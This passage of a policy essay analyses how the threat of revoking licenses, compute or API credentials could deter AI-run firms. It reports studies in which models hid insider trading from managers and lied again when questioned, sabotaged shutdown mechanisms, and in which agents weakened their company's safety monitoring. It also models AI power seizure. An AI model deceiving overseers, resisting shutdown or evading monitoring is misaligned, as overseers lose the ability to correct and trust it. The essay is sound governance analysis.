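This makes the thesis a counterpart of franchise value. Let W be how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if the firm keeps its license, and W₀ how much it expects to achieve if the firm loses it. Let g be what the AI gains toward its goal from misconduct, while q is again the chance of revocation. An AI that consistently pursues its goal will obey the rule if

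g ≤ q(W − W₀)

The same condition applies to the AI, with progress toward its goal in place of the owners' dollars. Suppose the AI's goal is to fill as many prescriptions as possible. It expects to fill 10 million with the license and none without it, and the chance of revocation is 50%. The threat then deters any violation that would gain it less than 5 million prescriptions. But if the AI could move to another chain after revocation and fill 9 million there, the threat would deter only violations that gain it less than 500,000.

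The A-corp's profits also belong to its human owners, who could take out all the money and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its assets on their own goals. That would give the AIs more to lose, but it would also give a budget to systems whose goals nobody fully understands, including any that were behaving well only temporarily.

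### Looking ahead, making the connection and needing this firm

The condition assumes that the AI plans over the whole life of the license. The firm in the earlier examples earns $10 million a year from a license worth $90 million. If its owners tell an agent to maximize profit through the end of next year, the agent will count only $9 million of the license's value. A 50% chance of revocation would then deter only violations worth less than $4.5 million, instead of $45 million. An agent that handles one order at a time would ignore the license altogether.

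Owners can correct this by telling the agent what the license is worth, but the agent may lose track of that instruction, as the Stockholm café's agent lost track of its old orders. Hadfield and Koh raise the stranger possibility that AI agents might choose what to remember or change their own preferences partway through a long series of dealings. An agent that expected to have different goals next year might have little reason to protect next year's profits.

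The AI also has to connect the penalty with its own act. Project Vend's agents could hardly have made that connection with the onion contract, since they seem not to have considered the law at all.

Even agents that can see punishment happening may not learn from it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a ten-round game in which each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. When people could punish each other, their final-round contributions were about twelve tokens higher than when they could not. With AI agents, punishment lowered final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Some of the agents punished whoever had contributed most, which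 would discourage contributions. A regulator that explains its decisions should get better results.

Finally, the AI's goal has to depend on this particular firm. Arbel and colleagues discuss a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. Several models resisted shutdown more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. If a model treats its copies as partial substitutes for itself, it may lose little when one firm closes and its copies keep running elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences, and a threat can't deter an AI that lacks a fairly stable goal.

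### Experiments with penalties

Arbel and colleagues note that AI agents already work around obstacles, for example by moving a job to the cloud when a computer is too slow, and infer that the agents will also respond to legal penalties. But unlike the delay from a slow computer, a legal penalty is uncertain and comes later.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. Under pressure from its manager to perform, the model illegally traded on an insider tip about a merger, then hid the reason for the trade from the manager. Strict instructions made the deception less common but did not end it.

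Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the same scenario with seven open-weight models. Either a single agent did everything or three agents divided the work, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy, and one making the trade and reporting to the manager. They also varied what the agents knew about their situation. Each figure below is based on 2,800 runs.

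| Situation in the simulation | Single agents that made the illegal trade | Teams that made the illegal trade |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of getting caught | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| High risk of getting caught | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Serious threat to the organization | 41.5% | 95.6% |

A higher risk of detection cut illegal trading by about half among single agents but by only about a tenth among teams. This is a problem for licensing because an AI-run firm of any size will probably use a team. The last row is worrying too, because a firm about to lose its license also faces a serious threat.

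Agents that made the illegal trade nearly always concealed the reason, even when the risk of detection was high. When the manager asked directly, almost every team that had lied in its report lied again. A regulator that relied on the firm's own reports would therefore catch few violations, which lowers q.

Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading, worked much better than raising the risk of detection. The training cut the share of all team runs in which the agents kept lying under questioning from 62% to 15%, while going from a low to a high risk of detection cut it only from about 59% to 56%. A developer can easily do this kind of training, but the possible loss of a trading firm's license gives the developer little reason to.

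*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether agents respond to the size of a penalty. Twelve models had to buy office supplies under a rule that required them to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the instructions stated the rule as a command and did not mention a fine. It obeyed 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and every time when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The model behaved much like the firm in the deterrence formula, which doesn't value obeying the law for its own sake and won't spend $2,400 to avoid a small chance of losing the same amount. Five of the other models obeyed every time even with the small,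 unlikely fine.

The company, not the agent, would have paid the fine. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have taken it into account anyway, presumably because its instructions were to keep costs down. This is some of the best evidence that a threat to a firm can influence the AI that runs it, even when the AI has nothing of its own to lose. The effect depends on the AI knowing about the penalty and on its owners wanting it to protect the company's money.

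Other pressures could easily outweigh the penalty. In a version that only described the regulation and mentioned the small fine, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time once an employee said the order was urgent. News about other firms strongly increased compliance. When the agents learned that another company had paid a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% of purchases. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. A regulator that revoked one license might influence many AI-run firms if the news reached their agents.

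Agents also respond to penalties they have already received. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI-run firms competing in a simulated market for two products, where they could earn more if each dominated one product. The study compared firms under no rules, firms under a written ban on collusion, and firms under the same ban with enforcement. Penalties started with a warning, then rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and finally to suspension from the market for a few rounds.

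Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition much like the one for licenses:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion. Each round, every firm also received a notice of whether it was under review and how it could return to good standing, so the agents didn't have to guess why they had lost money.

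The experiment is better evidence that enforcement corrects firms than that it deters them. In 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, at least one firm received a warning or a penalty, so most firms did something suspicious first and changed course later. Firms were suspended only 12 times, and none lost its place in the market permanently. A license regulator can correct a firm's behavior with warnings and fines, but the threat of revocation has to deter misconduct beforehand, because a closed firm cannot improve.

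An agent may also take a penalty into account and still misjudge it badly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes an AI seller that was told to exploit the small amount of dishonesty a reputation system would forgive. The seller lied far more than the system tolerated, ruined its reputation, and did at least ten times as much harm to consumers as a seller that had judged the limit correctly. An agent like this could lose its owners a $90 million license by taking a risk they would not have approved.

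Most of the models in these experiments were weaker than the best ones now on sale. Stronger models would probably estimate the expected penalty more accurately, but they would also be better at hiding a violation.

### Starting again under a new name

The deterrence formula assumes that a firm can't easily reopen under another name, but an AI-run firm could do so within a day. Its owners could load the agents' instructions and memory into a new company, whereas a human business would have to rehire its staff.

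Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) analyzed a similar problem among people who could change their names freely on the internet. Someone who cheats under one name can return under another and look exactly like an honest newcomer. Other users protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly until they have earned some trust. This makes cheating less attractive, because a cheat who returns under a new name faces the same treatment again, but honest newcomers face it too.

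The same reasoning applies to licenses. Suppose the firm that earns $10 million a year can start again under a new name, but the new firm earns nothing until it has a license and customers' trust. Suppose also that the chance of revocation is 50%.

| Time until the new firm earns as much as the old one | Loss from revocation | Largest gain that the threat outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | nothing | nothing |
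| 1 year | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| 2 years | $17.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 5 years | $36.9 million | $18.4 million |
| The firm can never return | $90 million | $45 million |

A five-year delay still provides less than half the deterrence of a permanent ban, and it would keep out many honest start-ups. As alternatives, Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, which has much the same drawback, and a name that each person can obtain only once, so that nobody can return under a new one.

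A-corps could work like this for human owners, because the registry would record who they are. It could refuse a new A-corp to anyone whose last one had lost its license. It could also check for the reverse of Pfizer's maneuver, in which a shell company took the punishment while the real business carried on. Owners might still register A-corps in the names of relatives or friends, as people have always been able to do.

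Nobody has an equally good way to give an AI a single identity that it can't replace. If the ban covered the model, it would close every law-abiding business that used the same one. If it covered only the copy that broke the rule, the owners could start another copy in seconds. A more promising approach is to treat a new firm as the old one's successor if it takes over the old firm's instructions, stored memory and customer accounts. The owners could evade this by starting from nothing, but they would lose whatever the agent had learned about the business.

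Arbel and colleagues raise identity-switching as an objection but don't answer it. They say only that registering and funding each new A-corp would cost money, which should discourage AIs from creating one for every task. A few thousand dollars in fees might prevent that, but it would not stop an agent that could make millions from a single fraud.

Some AI agents may also look for places where nobody punishes them. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents could join a group that punished members who failed to contribute or one with no enforcement. Agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents based on models trained to reason at length joined the group without enforcement and took advantage of it. If AI managers could choose where to register their next companies, the most calculating managers might leave countries with strict licensing.

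### Whom would a license have influenced at OpenAI?

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents accessed outside computer systems without permission or weakened the company's own safety monitoring. OpenAI did not need a license to develop or run these agents, so we can only estimate what the threat of losing a license would have changed.

The threat of losing a license would mainly have influenced OpenAI's managers. OpenAI had developed the models and was running many of the agents itself, so it had the most to lose and was best able to prevent incidents. It could have isolated its tests more thoroughly, given the agents less access to the internet or delayed some of the work. Suppose its license was worth $500 billion and each serious incident carried a one in 1,000 chance of losing it. Preventing one incident would then have been worth $500 million to the company,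 enough to justify spending a great deal on security. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to avoid such incidents, including its reputation and the risk of new laws, and they happened anyway. Nobody can say how much a license would have added to those reasons.

The threat of losing the license would probably have had little direct effect on the agents. In some cases they had treated a routine instruction as permission to interfere with the monitoring, and an agent that believes it has permission has no reason to weigh a penalty. OpenAI could have told its agents that the company might lose its license if they broke in, and the purchasing experiment suggests that some models would have taken this into account. But it could also have told them more plainly not to break in, or trained them not to.

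A license could also have made the incidents harder to discover. The public knows about many of them because OpenAI chose to publish them. If each report had put the whole company at risk, its lawyers would have had a strong reason to advise silence. A licensing law would therefore need to be lenient with companies that promptly report and fix problems, and revoke licenses only from those that hide incidents or let the same failure happen again.

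## Which permissions could be withdrawn: permits, compute or API credentials?

A pharmacy that runs on rented agents could lose three permissions: its government permit to trade, its access to compute and its API credential.

| | Permit | Compute | API credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | A government agency | A cloud company; in some proposals, whoever issues licenses for chips | The company that hosts the model |
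| How fast it acts | From an email to years of appeals | Minutes for a cloud account; a chip license has to run out | Seconds or minutes |
| What it stops | One activity in one place | One customer's work, or everything on a chip | One key, one account or a whole company |
| Appeal | Usually a hearing, then the courts | The contract; the courts if a government gave the order | The provider's own review, then a lawsuit over the contract |
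| How easily a firm can replace it | Hardly at all in the same place | Easily for a shop, with great difficulty for a frontier developer | Often within days |

For deterrence, replacement matters most, because a firm has little to fear from losing something it can buy elsewhere next week.

### Utah's permits for AI prescribers

Utah lets AI systems do work that normally requires a medical license. A 2024 state law created an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In one pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In another, an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments.

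Neither AI holds a license to practice medicine. The state has promised not to enforce certain licensing rules as long as the company follows an agreed safety plan. Without that promise the prescriptions would be illegal, so in practice the promise is a license for an AI-run service.

Both Utah pilots reduce doctors' oversight in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although its title calls it a draft, requires a doctor to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Nolla's first two stages cover fewer patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*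 (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them daily after the fact for 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027.

Few licenses are easier to revoke than Doctronic's. Either side can end the agreement by email, at any time and for any reason, and the company loses its protection when it receives the notice. Doctronic could go to a Utah court, but it is hard to see what it would argue, since the state doesn't need a reason. The federal rule that gives license holders a second chance does not bind a state office. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem before ending the agreement.

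These permits are worth little at first. Nolla's price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If 600 patients in the first two stages each paid that for a full year, Nolla would collect about $36,000. Its main potential loss is the much larger business it could build if the pilot goes well. Staged oversight suits this pattern because doctors check every prescription while the company has little to lose and check fewer as the permit becomes more valuable.

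On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, called for an immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it missed its safety benchmarks. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board. Meanwhile, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to add a condition requiring Doctronic to have access to patients' existing health records.

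Refusing to suspend the AI was reasonable, since a doctor was already checking its every decision. But officials can't have been worried about disruption, because the pilot had reached at most 250 patients. The office that would have to end a pilot also approved it, and ending it early could look like admitting a mistake. The chance of revocation is therefore probably lower than the agreement's wording suggests.

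In the Doctronic agreement, Utah also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorized, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Ordinarily, a doctor who put their name to careless renewals could lose their license, and with it their career. Without that threat, deterrence depends more on the company's permit and on lawsuits, which injured patients can still bring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla protects such lawsuits by forbidding the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

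A permit covers one activity in one place, as Cruise's did in California. Doctronic can't transfer its permission without the state's consent, and no one else in Utah can issue a replacement. But if it lost the Utah pilot, it would lose only the profit that AI renewals add, and it could still sell the $39 video visits with human doctors that it offers in all 50 states.

A state's permission may not be enough for an AI service to operate. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it is, the FDA could stop the service even if Utah wanted it to continue.

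### Identity checks on cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of compute verify their customers and report suspicious ones, as banks do. The requirement would apply above a threshold that officials would adjust as the technology changed. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a government can't easily recall a chip after it has shipped, but a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer does and suspend access at any time.

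The proposal goes further than current American rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department bar particular foreigners from holding accounts. The department did not issue a final rule in 2024 or 2025. The reporting duty came from an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote use of advanced chips much as it controls exports.

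All of these measures target foreign customers, so they would do little about an American firm that rents compute to run a dishonest business. The framework that Romney and his colleagues published in 2024 was broader, but the bill that followed it lapsed.

Cloud companies can already suspend customers under their contracts, and sometimes do. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. The suspension was targeted and left Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military in place. It was also easy to get around. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

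A frontier developer would find it much harder to switch cloud providers, because few could supply 100,000 advanced chips at short notice. But some of the largest developers own their data centers, and identity checks on cloud customers don't apply to a company using its own.

### Chips that stop working without a license

A license built into the chip could reach those companies too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a scheme in which each chip needs a digital license, a kind of temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. It would work like this:

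1. The license provider signs a license with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, so it can recognize a forgery.
2. The license names one chip, so the owner can't use it on others. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so the owner can't reuse an old license.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for instance in clock cycles.
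4. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets a new license.

The provider can therefore revoke a license by declining to renew it. Nobody has to find the chip or send it an order.

The size of the allowance determines how much work a developer can do after the regulator decides to stop it. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. The run would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER text, in about 29 days. If each license allowed 30 days of work, a developer that had just renewed could finish the run after the regulator decided to stop it. If each license allowed one day, the developer could complete less than 4% of the run. With very short licenses, however, a fault at the license provider could shut down thousands of compliant data centers overnight.

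Some parts of the scheme already exist, but the complete scheme is still a proposal. Many personal computers have a feature called Secure Boot, which checks that the machine's basic software is genuine before starting it. Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license, and modern AI chips already measure much of their own activity. O'Gara and colleagues call research on the complete scheme nascent. The hardest problem is that the chip's owner may be the attacker. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but this chip would have to resist a company or government that has physical access to it and would gain a fortune by disabling the meter.

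When a cloud company owns a chip, letting the chip's license expire would stop every customer whose work runs on it. Regulators would do better to use license expiry against a developer with its own data center and leave the cloud company to suspend individual customers.

### How a provider cuts off a customer

An API credential is usually a key, a long string of characters that the customer's software sends with every request. The provider checks the key and refuses the request if the key is disabled. Disabling one key is useful if it has been stolen, but it hardly punishes the customer, who can create another in a minute. Suspending the account disables all of its keys. Banning the company or person behind the account also keeps them from opening a new one, if the provider can recognize them when they come back.

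Cutting off access takes seconds, but finding the misconduct takes much longer. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and it linked them to the Chinese state. It investigated for ten days, banning the hackers' accounts as it identified them.

Recognizing a banned customer is harder still, and banning an account deters very little if the customer has thousands of others. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

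Providers can also issue credentials that expire, often within an hour. The customer's software requests a new one before the old one expires, and the provider refuses if it has suspended the customer. This works much like a chip license. The drawback is that a suspension may not take effect immediately, because some systems accept a credential until it expires without checking with the provider. An agent that makes ten purchases a second could make 36,000 more after being suspended if its credential had an hour left.

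Delegation complicates revocation because an agent may pass part of its authority to other agents, which may pass on part of theirs. If each agent has an independent key, the provider has to find and disable them all. A better design derives each delegated credential from the one above it, so that canceling the first cancels the rest.

Blycha and colleagues built their plan for revoking an agent's authority on this principle. Much as with the A-corp's certificates, a company would register an agent and link it to an identified person or business. Revocation would then go as follows:

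1. A trigger occurs, such as a breach of contract or an unregistered copy of the agent.
2. The system enforces any notice period, or time to put things right, that the parties agreed on beforehand.
3. It cancels the agent's credential and every credential derived from it.
4. Other businesses' software refuses any transaction under a canceled credential.
5. The system records when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped.

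Withdrawing an agent's permissions doesn't require its cooperation, which is valuable because some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The agent can keep running, but nobody in the system will deal with it. If a complete stop would do too much damage, the system can narrow the agent's authority instead. For example, a pharmacy's agent might keep refilling prescriptions but lose the power to approve new ones.

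The design also addresses a legal problem that a simple key doesn't. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorized can remain bound by deals the agent makes after its authority ends, if the other party acts in good faith and hasn't heard about the change. Agents can make many deals before other parties find out. If the other party's software receives the cancellation and refuses the deal, no deal is made that could bind the company.

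The system is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among their open questions. They also accept that it can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system. It can only limit what that copy obtains from participating businesses, so its effectiveness depends on how many join.

### Licenses and records for agents

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like the occupational licenses of human professionals. An agent would need particular training before anyone could deploy it in law, finance or critical infrastructure. It might also have to do business only on approved platforms. This would combine a permit with a credential. A licensing body would decide which agents are fit for the work, and the platform would automatically block the others. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies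 should issue the licenses.

Either would need reliable records, but it is hard to say how long those records should last. A long memory lets future partners punish bad behavior, but it could also lead everyone to refuse forever to deal with an agent that broke a contract by accident. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which erasing some records helps, partly because customers otherwise concentrate on a few agents with long, favorable histories. They also cite a model in which players can tamper with their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down when players live for a very long time, but it sometimes survives when their lives are of medium length. Software can run for as long as someone pays for it, so a registry for agents needs records that are very hard to alter.

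One working registry, ERC-8004, lacks such safeguards. Launched in January 2026, it is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and its customers can leave ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied every registration and rating on three blockchains up to mid-May.

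| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers showing signs of coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of more than 170,000 registrations led to an agent that a customer could apparently reach. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the entries. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can still do so through other accounts. The median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation was less than six cents on all three blockchains. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for a service, but they don't have to. A third part of the standard, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not launched.

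Even if someone could remove an agent from this registry, removal would not deter its owner, who could register another for pennies. The owner could also buy an identity with a clean record, since each one is a tradable token. A useful registry would have to make new identities expensive, as Werbach's bonds do, or tie them to people and limit each person to one.

### Only the irreplaceable part counts

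The deterrence formula uses the profit a firm earns above what it could earn without its permission. So far a firm without its permission has mostly earned nothing. If it can switch to a substitute and earn π₀ a year, the condition becomes

G ≤ qδ(π − π₀)/(1 − δ)

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year with a leading model and could earn $7 million with an open-weight model on rented machines. Losing its API credential would cost it $3 million a year, not $10 million. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the largest gain that the threat outweighs falls from $45 million to $13.5 million.

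Difficulty in switching providers strengthens the threat only a little. If the firm earned nothing for a year while it rebuilt its software, the limit would rise to about $16.7 million. If another provider sold a model that earned the firm $9.9 million, the limit would be only $450,000. Competition between providers is good for customers, but it removes most of the deterrent effect of any one provider's threat.

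Providers could restore the threat's force by sharing a list of banned customers. The firm above would then have to use the open-weight model, and the limit would return to $13.5 million. If cloud companies used the same list, the firm would also need its own machines. Each of these steps would strengthen the threat, but would also increase the harm to an honest firm listed by mistake.

The most effective permission to threaten therefore differs from firm to firm. A pharmacy can change its model and its cloud company, but it can't legally sell prescription drugs without a state license, so the full $45 million depends on the license. For a frontier developer, the hardest permission to replace is more likely to be access to compute. An online business that needs no special permit and can run on an open-weight model may have no permission it couldn't replace, so a regulator would have to rely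 on fines, bonds or criminal law.

Threatening to withdraw several permissions at once deters a firm less than the sum of the separate threats. A pharmacy that has lost its state license has no use for its API credential, so losing both is hardly worse than losing the license alone.

### When the supplier has interests of its own

A provider can stop an AI-run firm in seconds, while an agency may need years. But leaving the decision to providers creates a conflict of interest, because they sell to these firms and sometimes compete with them.

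In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a company that made a coding tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Nobody had accused it of harming anyone, but press reports said OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf regained its access when a different company bought it in July.

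In late July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry. According to WIRED, Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and for comparing models.

A supplier is entitled to choose its customers, and neither decision was necessarily improper. But a firm that might lose access because of a takeover rumor has less reason to behave well to keep it. Suppose the firm with the open-weight fallback has a 10% chance each year of losing access to its leading model through no fault of its own. The earlier formula for regulators' mistakes then lowers the limit from $13.5 million to about $5.7 million.

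Suppliers may also be too lenient. A provider that earns $50 million a year from a customer has a reason not to look closely at what the customer's agents are doing. Chip licensing could also create conflicts of interest. O'Gara and colleagues note that chipmakers could use such controls to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia, for instance, could stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips, so a mechanism that a government introduced for safety would also protect the company's prices.

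Officials could also get around legal limits on their own powers by privately asking a supplier to cut a company off. A company that loses a federal license is entitled to notice and usually a hearing. If an official instead persuades a cloud provider to close the company's account, the company may get neither and may never learn who asked.

Blycha and colleagues observe that the owners of AI systems owe the public few duties beyond those in their contracts and the law. They want the infrastructure for controlling agents to be held by people with duties like those of officers of a court. Although they hope to supply such infrastructure themselves, the concern is sound. A law could require providers to give written reasons for a suspension and allow an appeal to someone outside the company, and it could forbid cutoffs meant to weaken a rival.

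In the most serious cases, a public body should decide and the supplier should carry out the decision. For example, a state that had revoked a pharmacy's license could order the model's provider to disable the pharmacy's credentials within the hour. Providers would still need to act alone in an emergency, such as when an agent is carrying out a cyberattack, but the law could make an emergency suspension expire after a few days unless the public body confirmed it.

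## When would the threat of revocation fail or backfire?

A license worth $90 million cannot deter every crime, and a firm or an AI that expects to lose the license anyway may behave worse than it would have without the threat. Regulators can fix some of these failures by changing how they use the threat, but they need a different tool for others.

### Gains larger than the license

The firm in the earlier examples has a license that will bring in future profits worth $90 million today. Suppose it sees a chance to make $200 million from a fraud. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it and revoke the license, the firm would come out $110 million ahead. Better detection can't deter this fraud, because the firm never loses more than the license is worth.

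Taking the money back helps deter fraud. If a firm that gets caught loses both the $200 million and the license, a 69% chance of getting caught is enough to make the fraud unprofitable on average. But a court can only seize what it can find, and some gains are not money.

The worst misconduct an AI developer could commit is of this second kind. Its managers, or its AI systems, might use a powerful model to take lasting control of an industry or a government. If they succeeded, no regulator would be in a position to revoke anything, so they would lose the license only if they failed. Let s be the chance of success, P the value of the power and F the franchise value of the license. The threat deters the attempt only if

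sP ≤ (1 − s)F, which means s ≤ F/(F + P)

If the license is worth $500 billion and the power the plotters seek is worth $10 trillion to them, the threat of revocation works only if their chance of success is below about 5%. The more they value power, the closer that limit gets to zero.

Regulators would do better to act on the steps that lead up to such an attempt. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest legal duties for AIs not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. Because a breach might harm nobody at the time, they would base the penalty on how much closer it brought the AI to being ungovernable.

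Revoking a license for the steps leading up to a fraud can deter a firm that would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught at the end. Suppose the $200 million fraud pays off only after ten separate violations, and the firm has an 11% chance of losing its license at each one. It would complete the fraud only about 31% of the time, so its expected gain would be about $62 million, roughly the same as its expected loss. A slightly higher chance of detection at each step would then deter it. But the law would have to forbid those steps, and some of them, such as buying chips and hiring lobbyists, are things honest companies also do.

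### When the future is short

The threat of revocation is weaker in an endgame, when a firm expects little future business. If the firm in the example has five more years of profit after this one, the threat outweighs a gain of up to $18.4 million, compared with $45 million if the firm expects to operate forever.

An arrangement that depends on trust can collapse much sooner. Suppose the owner of an A-corp promises its AI manager $1 million to spend on the AI's own goals at the end of every year in which the AI keeps honest accounts. No court will enforce the promise, and both know the business will close after ten years.

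1. At the end of year ten, the owner needs nothing more from the AI and has no reason to pay.
2. The AI foresees this, so it has no reason to be honest in year ten.
3. The owner expects dishonesty in year ten whatever happens, so paying at the end of year nine gains nothing.
4. The AI foresees that too, and the same reasoning runs back to year one.

Klein and Leffler found the same unraveling between firms and their customers. Cooperation between humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model has the same weakness, and they acknowledge that it holds only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance.

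Few firms know their closing date. An AI developer is more likely to face a risk each year that its license will become worthless for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Call the yearly chance h. Each later year's profit then arrives only if the license has kept its value until then, so the condition for honesty becomes

G ≤ qδ(1 − h)π/(1 − δ(1 − h))

With π = $10 million, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the limit falls quickly as h rises.

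| Yearly chance that the license becomes worthless anyway (h) | Value today of future profits | Largest gain that the threat outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $90 million | $45 million |
| 10% | $42.6 million | $21.3 million |
| 30% | $17 million | $8.5 million |
| 50% | $8.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 70% | $3.7 million | $1.8 million |

At 30%, the license lasts a little over three years on average, and the threat has less than a fifth of its original force. That figure may not be too high for AI. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with the more capable Astra within about three months, and a developer that falls a year behind may find few customers for its models.

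An AI manager can have a much shorter future than the firm it runs, because the owners can replace it and keep the license. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI systems may soon design and train more capable successors by themselves, which would speed up replacement. Suppose a manager expects a 70% chance each year of being replaced by a model with different goals, and values only profits earned while it is in charge. The threat of revocation would then deter it only from violations that gain it up to $1.8 million, although its owners have $90 million at stake. If the successor would pursue the same goals, the AI may care just as much about profits earned after it is replaced.

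Races for a decisive lead also shorten the time for which a license is valuable, but the threat of revocation deters laggards less than leaders. Suppose the winner will gain $1 trillion, everyone else's license will become worthless, and skipping a safety test raises a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points. A leader with a 50% chance of winning would raise its expected gain from $500 billion to $550 billion by skipping the test, so a 10% chance of losing its license before the race ends would be enough to deter it. A laggard with a 5% chance would double its expected gain from $50 billion to $100 billion, so only a chance of revocation above 50% would deter it.

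Those figures depend on the regulator acting before the race ends. If the race takes one year and revocation takes three, the winner may be too powerful to shut down by then, and the losers will have nothing left for the regulator to take away.

The threat of revocation is weaker against a developer in its final year, which has little future business to lose. Requiring a bond partly solves this problem by keeping some of the developer's money at stake. The government can also prosecute managers, who still have careers to protect when the company is closing. If developers are racing each other, the government needs orders that take effect within days.

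### The AI that waits

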